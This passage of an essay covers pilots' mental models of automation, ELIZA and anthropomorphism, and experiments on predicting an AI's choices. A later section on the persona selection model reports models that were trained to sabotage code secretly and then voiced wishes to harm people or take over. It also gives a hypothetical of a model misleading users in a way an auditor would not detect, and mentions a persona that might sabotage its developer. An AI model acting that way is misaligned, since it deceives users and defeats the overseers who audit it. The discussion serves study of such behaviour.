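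*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, a larger study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, supports this. It analysed 178 questionnaires in which airline pilots explained unexpected behaviour by automation that was working as designed. The share who gave only acceptable explanations ranged from 83 per cent for the easiest event to 21 per cent for the hardest. In the easiest, an aircraft turned too sharply towards the radio beam that leads to the runway and flew through it. Pilots could explain this by analogy with their own flying, because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot in the same way. In the hardest, an aircraft on a programmed descent missed the heights it was supposed to cross. Explaining that requires knowing how the computer uses data that it does not display. The captains had, on average, more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers, but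 the researchers found no relation between experience and performance.

### An altitude capture, step by step

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator's mental model did not predict. Many surprises come from mode confusion, where the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives the example of the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew probably confused angle of descent with rate of descent, which shared a display. They meant 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, and 87 people died. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) points out that such an error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently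 in different modes.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a less serious event that is simple enough to follow in full. It comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. On the MD-88, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. Separately, the pilot can arm altitude capture, a setting that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the altitude on a dial. Near that altitude, the autopilot switches to another pitch mode, also called altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. When the autopilot switches to this mode, it disarms the altitude capture setting.

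The crew had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. At 4,000 feet he switched to a fixed airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot changed to altitude capture mode. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a warning sounding.

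His explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had later disarmed it. Rushby assumed that a pilot might reasonably hold a simpler model in which capture is on or off, and stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The table compares that model with the autopilot's actual state. It omits the change to a fixed airspeed, which made no difference.

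| Event | Real pitch mode | Real capture armed? | Capture in the pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | Off | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | On | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | On | Yes |
| Pilot changes vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | On | No |

The last column applies a rule that Rushby wrote to compare the two. Capture should be on in the pilot's model exactly when the real autopilot is going to stop at the altitude, which it will do if either of two conditions holds:

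capture on in the pilot's model = (capture armed) or (pitch mode is altitude capture)

In the third row, the real capture is no longer armed, but the right-hand side is still true because the pitch mode is altitude capture. The pilot's model leaves out that pitch mode, which so far does no harm. In the fourth row, neither condition holds, so nothing limits the climb, but in the pilot's model the aircraft is about to level off.

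Turning the same wheel a moment earlier would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet. When the autopilot changed mode, one small window on the display went blank and another showed the new pitch mode, but a tenth of a second was too short for anyone to read the windows and hold back.

A mode change that also depended on distance from the target altitude contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection put the automation into a descent mode in which the engines idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to regain enough power.

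### Searching every sequence

Rushby used a model checker, a program that explores every state a described system can reach, to find sequences like the captain's before they happen. He described the autopilot and the pilot's model together as a single set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state consists of the pitch mode (one of four), whether capture is armed, and whether capture is on in the pilot's model, so there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. Four of the six rules represent pilot actions, such as choosing a pitch mode or pressing the capture button, and the other two represent the aircraft nearing the altitude and reaching it.

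The program begins at the starting state and applies every rule that can operate there. It records each new state, checks whether the autopilot and the pilot's model still agree, and applies the rules to the new states in turn. When the rules produce no more new states, it has covered every possible sequence, however long, because a longer sequence could only pass through the same states again. If it finds a disagreement, it prints the steps that led there. Rushby's program took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time to print the sequence in the table.

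He then tried a repair proposed by Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, which kept the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The search found a new disagreement, because pressing the altitude-hold button now cancelled the capture, contrary to the pilot's model. He corrected that, and the search found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the capture while the aircraft was already levelling off, it would level off anyway. After a third change, no disagreement remained. Leveson and Palmer had examined the design by hand and warned that their repair might conflict with other aims, but they had not reported either of these problems.

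Test pilots can fly only a small sample of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware that searching all of a simplified description usually finds more faults than testing part of the real system. Model checkers, which perform such searches, routinely handle tens of millions of states. But the search covers only the description, and Rushby acknowledged that he had no idea whether his matched the real autopilot. His description also allowed sequences that could not physically occur, such as reaching the altitude before coming near it, so an analyst has to check that each reported fault is possible.

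Rushby's search shows even less about how real pilots think. He chose the pilot's model because it seemed plausible, and he did not claim that the captain or anyone else held it. He could imitate forgetting by adding a rule that flipped the pilot's belief about capture at arbitrary moments, but his description does not represent a pilot being busy, looking elsewhere or failing to recall the right model in time. Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish four causes of mode confusion: the operator knows the wrong thing about the system, wrongly leaves out something that matters for safety, fails to observe an event, or makes a slip in working through a correct model. Rushby's search is best at finding problems with the first cause, wrong knowledge of the system. The pilots who looked at a display for minutes without noticing the missing symbols had a problem with the third, failing to observe an event.

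Bredereke and Lankenau also think it is too strict to require that the mental model match the system exactly. On their definition, a surprise occurs only when the operator perceives the system doing something that the mental model rules out, or failing to do something that the model requires. A vague model can therefore be safe. If a pilot knows that she cannot tell which of two things the autopilot will do, neither will surprise her. But she has to keep both possibilities in mind, and people can't do that for long without making mistakes.

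### A component missing from the model

The MD-88 captain's mental model lacked one exception, but Boeing 737 MAX pilots' models lacked an entire component, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would feel like its predecessor to fly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

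On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times with the switches on his control column before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft then crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Neither the pilots' manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS, which the committee listed among the contributing factors. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the manual.

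The pilots' experience of earlier 737s made matters worse in one respect. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column interrupts an automatic nose-down movement of the tail, so a pilot who relied on that experience would have expected pulling back to help. MCAS disabled this function while it was operating, because otherwise pulling back would have stopped it.

Boeing had assumed that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they would recognise a fault in it as a runaway tail, an emergency they had trained for, and switch off the motor. The crew who had flown the same aircraft the evening before did that, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely without knowing what they had stopped. So a functional model can be enough for a successful intervention, but it was not enough on the next flight, where the tail moved in bursts instead of continuously while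 the crew were also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator without reproducing those other alerts.

Telling pilots about the component did not fully solve the problem either. Boeing issued instructions after the Lion Air crash, but in March 2019 MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX after another sensor fault, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report records that the crew cut off the motor but then could not move the tail with the hand wheel.

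### Bad designs or wrong models?

In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) argues that most of the automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent" them accurately, rather than from an operator who happens to hold a wrong model. He and his colleagues had searched descriptions of the autopilots of the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Each time, they used a plausible mental model to find the sequences behind surprises that pilots had reported, and they traced those surprises to changes of state that the pilot could not see. If operators' wrong models were the cause, the remedy would seem to be better instruction, which a later section examines.

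The MD-88 case supports Rushby's argument less well than he suggests. The display did show the change of mode, and one extra rule would make the pilot's model accurate: changing the vertical speed after the aircraft has started to level off cancels the capture. Pilots can learn rules like that. Mauro and colleagues studied a related fault, in which an aircraft that had begun to capture an altitude ignored a new one and kept climbing. About half the pilots who considered it gave only acceptable explanations, though 42 per cent gave none. A captain who knew the rule could have left the wheel alone near 5,000 feet, or checked the display again after turning it. The design is still at fault because it requires the pilot to remember a rare exception during a busy climb, which is a different reason from the one Rushby gives.

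The abandoned takeoff is a clearer case of missing knowledge. The throttles follow a fixed rule with one threshold, 64 knots, which a pilot can apply without hidden information. But sixteen of the twenty pilots left out the same step, so their individual failings can hardly be the main cause. They had all learned a procedure that works at higher speeds, and normal flying had given them almost no chance to learn at what speed it stops working.

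Even pilots who start with a correct model may not keep it. Rushby describes a theory by the researcher Denis Javaux that people simplify their models with experience, forgetting transitions that rarely occur and merging similar rules into one. Both processes would turn an accurate model of the MD-88 into the on-or-off model in the table, since in most climbs the pilot does not touch the vertical speed wheel during the few seconds when it matters. On this account the two explanations are connected, because a design that depends on rare exceptions will leave operators with wrong models, however well they learned at first. Rushby proposed that designers simplify the training manual's model in the same way and check whether the system still matches it.

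He did not count cases, so his word "most" remains unsupported. People also probably write up mainly the surprises in which the system did something odd, so published cases would tend to make design look like the main cause. Woods and Sarter conclude from their own studies and from accident reports that surprises are most likely when three things coincide: the system acts without an immediate command, the operator's model has a gap, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They think blaming designers is no more useful than blaming pilots.

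All three conditions were present on the 737 MAX and in the MD-88 simulator. The third largely determines how long operators keep a wrong model. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered their mistakes when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through its target altitude, rather than from the displays that show what the automation is doing. They sometimes discovered them too late to recover.

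## Why do people attribute minds to programs, and when is that a mistake?

An operator who lacks a good mental model of a machine can reason about it as if it were something familiar, and nothing is more familiar than other people. The classic example is Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed a reply. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping readers would stop marvelling at it and think "I could have written that".

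### How ELIZA replied

ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. In Weizenbaum's example, a user types "You are very helpful." The program looks up each word, finds only one keyword, "you", and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". It then tries the patterns listed under "you". The first requires the words "I remind you of" and fails. The second requires "I are", with anything before or after, and matches. The program cuts the sentence into four parts (nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful"), attaches the fourth to a stock phrase, and types "What makes you think I am very helpful". The same rules would turn "You are a wet Tuesday" into "What makes you think I am a wet Tuesday", because no step depends on what the copied words mean.

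Two refinements made the replies more convincing. Keywords had ranks, and "everybody" outranked "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind. ELIZA could therefore answer "I know everybody laughed at me" by asking who in particular. The program also stored reworded copies of some sentences containing "my" to use when a later sentence had no keyword. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that a boyfriend insisted on the visit. Much later the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that, apart from replies that used these stored sentences, each reply responded only to the sentence just before it, so any further continuity came from the reader.

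Weizenbaum chose a setting that encouraged people to attribute understanding to his program. The script imitated a psychotherapist, who can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the request has a purpose and credits the therapist with knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum called these assumptions the speaker's contribution to the conversation.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many. He had told new users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to step out of the role. When they did, the replies quickly got worse. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the illusion worked. But her request doesn't show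 that she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Weizenbaum nevertheless came to see the reactions to ELIZA as serious. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his 1976 remark that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

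Weizenbaum had already seen in 1966 why this mattered for oversight. ELIZA showed how easily a program could seem to understand, and whoever is responsible for acting on a computer's output has to judge whether to believe it, just as ELIZA's users did. One of the main aims of ELIZA's design was to hide its failures to understand, but Weizenbaum wrote that a program people could rely on would have to reveal them.

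### Why opacity invites the idea of a mind

ELIZA's users saw the program's input and output, but nothing in between. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo explained in *On seeing human* (2007) why such a situation encourages anthropomorphism. First, people know a great deal about other people, and this knowledge comes to mind easily, especially when a machine has a human feature such as a voice. Second, people want to understand and predict what other things do. Third, they want company, so someone who lacks it should be quicker to see a companion in a machine.

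Opacity leads people to attribute minds to programs mainly because they want to predict what the programs will do. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, people anthropomorphise more when they are anxious about an uncertain agent and when predicting it is important to them. Both conditions may well apply to operators responsible for a system they cannot follow. In *Making sense by making sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that unpredictability itself increases anthropomorphism. In one of their studies, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were also more inclined to describe them as having beliefs and desires. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that when people considered objects, the active brain regions were those used to work out what others are thinking. Epley suggests that seeing a mind in a machine may therefore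 be more than a metaphor, but the inference is loose because the same part of the brain can serve several purposes.

Pilots' remarks about their automation show that they want to predict what it will do. Woods and Sarter collected complaints such as "Stop interrupting me while I am busy", along with the familiar questions about what the system was doing and why. They also quote Lanir, an observer of human-computer interaction, who defined an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user has to think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". The definition is partly a joke, but it fits the psychologists' account. Pilots who cannot find the rule that governs the automation still have to anticipate what it will do, and they can imagine a temperament more easily than a table of mode changes.

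People can also treat a computer socially while knowing what it is. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. In the politeness experiment, Nass and colleagues had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then rate its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more highly, much as people soften their opinion of someone who asks for it in person. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result. Nass and Moon attributed such behaviour to habit, in which a few social cues trigger a familiar routine before people consider whether it applies. They did not count it as anthropomorphism, because the participants did not believe that computers deserved human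 treatment.

The groups were small, and the effect seems to have faded. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study, found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human, and suggests that the effect may occur only with new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should therefore still occur with chatbots, which give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. Even so, people do not treat programs and humans alike. In the experiment in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, everyone chatted by text with the same kind of scripted program, but those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to establish a relationship than the others did.

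### Three stances and an objection

These studies explain why people talk about machines as if they had minds, but not whether they are wrong to do so. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that such talk was often justified. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later work, he described three ways of predicting what something will do. A person taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A person taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. A person taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

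One objection to the intentional stance is that we can attribute beliefs and desires to anything, even a lectern, by saying that it stays where it is because it wants to. Dennett replied that this description adds nothing to what we can already predict about the lectern, whereas it helps a great deal in predicting a chess opponent. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further, claiming that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably and richly predictable from the intentional stance. Many people who find the stance useful do not accept that claim.

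The computer scientist John McCarthy defended a similar position in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. He was willing to say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He observed that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure people know, but most useful for those whose structure they know very incompletely. By that argument, operators should try it especially on systems they cannot see into.

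Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and a founder of the mathematical study of programs, wanted programmers to stop talking about programs as if they had minds. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), he complained of programs that "wanted", "knew" or "expected" things, and reported that each case had led to avoidable confusion. He even objected to the word "bug", because it suggests that something crept in while the programmer wasn't looking, when the programmer made an error. His deeper objection was that people act in time, so someone who pictures a program as a person follows it through one run after another. He thought it better to reason about the program's text, which covers every possible run at once. Rushby's search of the autopilot has that advantage over a story about what the autopilot was trying to do.

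The table applies the three stances to a thermostat, a chess program and the Dalmellington bug.

| System | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit | The heating comes on below the set temperature | It believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer |
| Chess program | Currents switch in a vast number of circuits | The program searches possible moves and picks the one with the best score | It sees the threat to its queen and will move her |
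| Horizon at Dalmellington | Currents switch in the branch's computer | The list of unfinished processes is not empty, so the last steps run again | It thinks it has not finished |

Talking about a thermostat's beliefs adds nothing, because an explanation from the design stance is just as short and gives the same predictions. Such talk can also mislead people into expecting the thermostat to act like a person, who might hurry on learning that someone is freezing. A simple on-off thermostat runs the heating at the same rate whether the room is one degree too cold or ten.

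Dennett's best case for attributing a mind to a program is the chess program. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses his example to explain why it can be more practical to say that a program "wants" to protect its queen than to describe its circuits. Working through the program's search by hand would take far too long, but an ordinary player can often guess its next move by asking what a good player would do. Dennett also reported a programmer's remark that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to opponents, who could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program contained such a principle. The tendency came from the combined effect of many other rules, so someone who wanted to fix it would have to study those rules.

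The intentional stance also fails to predict a well-known weakness of older chess programs. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead may give up a pawn to delay the loss of its queen until just beyond the limit of its search. It then scores the queen as saved, although it will lose the queen a move later and has lost the pawn as well. This mistake follows directly from the program's design, but nobody would predict it by asking what a sensible player wants.

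A mental description of the Dalmellington bug doesn't help an operator and can do harm. Fujitsu's engineers arrived at it only after reading the code, and it suggests the wrong remedy. People naturally repeat an instruction to someone who seems not to have heard it, but each repeat recorded another transfer. The design stance can also mislead. An operator who predicts from what Horizon was meant to do would expect one transfer, and would need to use the code as written to predict four.

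These examples suggest that Dennett and McCarthy are right about systems that reliably do their job well, because assuming such a system is rational helps predict what it will do, but that faults bear out Dijkstra's objection, because they come from details that no rational agent would share. Operators intervene mostly when something has gone wrong, so describing the system as if it had a mind tends to fail them when they need it most. However, Dijkstra was advising people who could read and rewrite the program, which most operators cannot do. With a language model, even the engineers cannot reason from the parameters as Dijkstra wanted.

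### Reading a mind into fluent text

Weizenbaum proposed testing understanding by whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they have been told, rather than whether they can keep a conversation going. ELIZA would have failed this test because it discarded nearly everything it was told. A user who treated it as a listener and asked it to sum up the conversation would have got another stock question. Current language models can sum up a long conversation and draw conclusions from it, so the intentional stance predicts far more about them than it did about ELIZA.

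Freire and colleagues think that this success makes misreading more likely. They call this linguistic pareidolia, after pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. Coherent, responsive text written in the first person gives readers a strong impression that someone is behind it, even when they know a program produced it. For most of history that impression was usually correct, because only people could produce such text. Descartes considered the one reliable outward sign of thought to be the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations. Language models now have much of that ability, so readers can no longer tell from the words alone what kind of process produced them.

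Ordinary grammar reinforces the impression that a program has a mind. Writing that a chatbot "says" Paris is the capital of France treats it as a speaker. Technical terms have the same effect. "Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a language model, suggests that the model was perceiving the world and briefly misperceived it. Freire and colleagues accept such words as shorthand if the writer makes clear how far they apply. They object when people go from describing a program's performance to claiming it has an inner capacity without separate evidence.

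Researchers have looked for that evidence inside the models. Freire and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board position, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed. Other work has found that a program can recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal numbers.

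Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed why a result of the second kind proves little. They took data about places, blurred the coordinates with random noise, added many meaningless columns and ran everything through a small, untrained neural network. A simple statistical fit to the network's internal numbers still produced a rough map of the world. This is a little unfair, because the blurred coordinates were part of the input, whereas a language model receives only the name of a place. But it does show that finding information in a network doesn't prove the network uses it. The Othello experiment did show that the network uses its internal record of the board, although such a record is much less than a human understanding of the game.

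### The case for psychological prediction

The strongest recent argument for describing AI assistants in psychological terms is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic. In their account, a language model first learns to predict text by and about people. To continue a story in which David wants the same job as Linda, it has to represent what each of them wants and knows, and so it learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, and that the user is interacting mainly with that character.

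They therefore separate the model from the Assistant, the character it writes. It may be a mistake to say that the model has beliefs and goals, but we can discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals as we discuss Hamlet's. If the model produces text by working out what such a character would say, an operator can predict the text by doing the same. The operator then has reason to expect humanlike behavior, including human faults, rather than the good moves expected of a chess program.

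The theory explains some results that otherwise look bizarre. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, the models also began to produce text about wanting to harm people or take over the world. The theory accounts for this because somebody who secretly sabotages a program is more likely to be malicious in other ways. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code, because complying with a request is not evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. In another case, after training on old-fashioned names for birds, a model gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

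Researchers also found evidence inside one OpenAI model that had turned malicious after such training. They identified a pattern of activity that was also present when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the bad behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. This is better evidence than the map of the world because the researchers changed the behaviour by changing the pattern.

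Most of these findings predate the 2026 statement of the theory, so they are better evidence that it can explain surprises than that it can predict them. The theory can also explain behaviour that is not human at all. Models with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one Claude model answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a competent assistant but did it badly, like an author who does not know the boiling point of water. This is plausible, but a theory that counts human-like behaviour as a success and other behaviour as poor acting is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying a character would count against it.

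Psychology may help an operator predict what an assistant will attempt better than where it will fail. Anthropomorphic projection means predicting that a system will choose or perform as people do, without enough evidence from its behaviour. A manager who has seen a mathematician solve hard problems can safely assume that the mathematician can compare two decimals. Assuming the same of a language model that solves hard problems is projection, so the manager has to check whether it can compare them.

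Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for. On one view, which they compare to an operating system running a simulation, the model has no aims of its own and all the goals belong to the character. On the opposite view, the model is an alien creature that wears the character as a mask and may have its own purposes. They found some evidence against the simplest version of the first view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the words of a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a probability puzzle, which the Assistant tends to prefer, and a plan to poison a city's water. The model gave "heads", the side for the puzzle, a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, the model before its second stage of training typically gave the two sides about even odds. So the Assistant's preferences had affected text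 in the user's voice.

They also describe an imaginary case in which psychological questions would mislead an overseer. A model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice telling a lie, or to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is still misled, but no character lies, because Bob really does not know. An auditor who searched the model for signs of lying might therefore find none.

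### Prediction and experience

None of these predictions requires the system to feel anything. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. It can be useful to describe a chess program as an agent even if nobody thinks it feels anything when it loses a piece.

Whether AI systems have experiences is a separate question that depends partly on which theory of consciousness is correct. A computer could in principle be conscious if the right organisation of information is enough, but if consciousness depends on features of living bodies, imitating what conscious beings do would not produce it. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected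 it or leaned against it. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70 per cent chance that they would exist by 2100.

What a model says about itself is weak evidence of whether it has a mind. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. On the persona theory, models make such remarks because they simulate a character based on people. If so, we should also expect them to report joy or distress whether or not anything felt them. Training a model to deny having feelings would not make its reports more reliable, since the denials would also come from training. It might even teach the model to portray someone who is hiding something.

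Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have experiences or moral standing. They still recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral standing, partly because of how mistreatment could affect its behaviour. A character who believes that people have mistreated it may bear a grudge, and a model that simulates such a character may sabotage its developer's work. This prediction could be correct even if the model has no experiences or moral standing. If a system did have experiences, how people treated it would matter even if it never resisted.

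Many ordinary users do not separate the two questions. Freire and colleagues cite research in which many people attributed some degree of consciousness to language models. People who were more familiar with the models and used them more often attributed more consciousness to them. Weizenbaum had expected a program to stop seeming magical once somebody explained its workings plainly enough. But using a language model often does not explain how it works, and nobody can yet explain that in full.

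## How does attributing a mind to a system distort oversight of it?

An operator who thinks of a system as a person may expect the wrong behaviour from it, give it the wrong tasks, trust it when it is unreliable, and blame the wrong party when something fails. Economists have tested the first two effects in experiments that paid participants for good answers. The evidence on trust is more mixed, and there is little evidence on blame.

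### Guessing what an AI will choose

Anthropomorphic projection is easiest to see in decisions that depend on taste. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 Americans made nine economic decisions for real money, paid in tokens worth a dollar per 1,000. They chose how much to bet in two gambles, said how large a payment would persuade them to wait an extra month, and decided in four problems how many tokens to give to a stranger. They also played two games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second, the player who names the number closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins.

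The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen in the same problems, and in a tenth problem that they had not faced themselves. They read the exact instructions given to the chatbot, which told it to answer on behalf of a busy human user, and they knew that it had answered each question thousands of times. A prediction within 10 per cent of its average choice earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. They did not know that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

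In the table, r shows where the average prediction fell between the average human choice (0) and GPT-4o's average choice (1). The last column, ρ, shows how strongly people's predictions followed their own choices. When ρ is 0.35, participants who gave away ten more tokens typically predicted that GPT-4o would give away 3.5 more.

| Problem | People's own average | Their average prediction | GPT-4o's average | r | ρ |
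|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet some of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Name the smallest sum in 60 days that beats 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
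| Give away some of 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, each worth two to the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, each worth half to the recipient | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (per cent cooperating) | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
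| Give away some of 200 tokens (prediction only) | – | 62 | 96 | – | – |

In all nine problems that people had faced themselves, the average prediction was far closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the first row, participants expected GPT-4o to bet more than people did, but it bet less. The r for that row understates the error because it uses only distances, so it counts an error in the wrong direction as a small step in the right one.

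GPT-4o's choices also don't fit a familiar kind of person. It gave away about half its tokens in the simplest giving problems but cooperated only a tenth of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who judged it generous from the giving problems would probably have mispredicted its choices in the dilemma.

He and colleagues call the pattern in the last column self-projection. People who took more risk expected GPT-4o to take more risk, and generous people expected it to be generous. In the tenth problem, participants predicted how much of 200 tokens GPT-4o would give away, without having made that choice themselves. Their choices in the other giving problems still predicted what they expected GPT-4o to give, so they were probably not just repeating remembered answers. Their choices in the gambles predicted it much less well. Participants seem to have attributed a trait to the system, such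 as their own degree of generosity.

Experience with AI made little difference. Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week, or who paid for a subscription, were no more accurate than the others and did not project their own choices significantly less. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large benefit from regular use. This may be because people who ask a chatbot for a decision do not usually write down beforehand what they expect it to say, so everyday use seldom tests their predictions. The 11 per cent of participants who copied text from the experiment's web page had errors about 15 per cent smaller, possibly because some of them put the questions to a chatbot instead of imagining how it would answer.

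In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants. They projected their own choices about as strongly as people did when predicting an AI's choices, but their average predictions were much more accurate because people do resemble one another on the whole. Self-projection therefore works fairly well for predicting other people but fails for a system whose choices are unlike people's.

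The size of r depends on the AI model. The researchers used GPT-4o, which is now old, and had it answer without writing out any reasoning first. In a few problems, people's predictions came closer to the choices of some other models of the time, and a 2026 model might behave more as people expect. Self-projection should be harder to remove, because if a cautious user and a bold one each expect the same system to share their attitude to risk, at least one of them is wrong, however well it is trained.

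### A formula for projection

He and colleagues put both kinds of projection into one equation:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × the AI's bias

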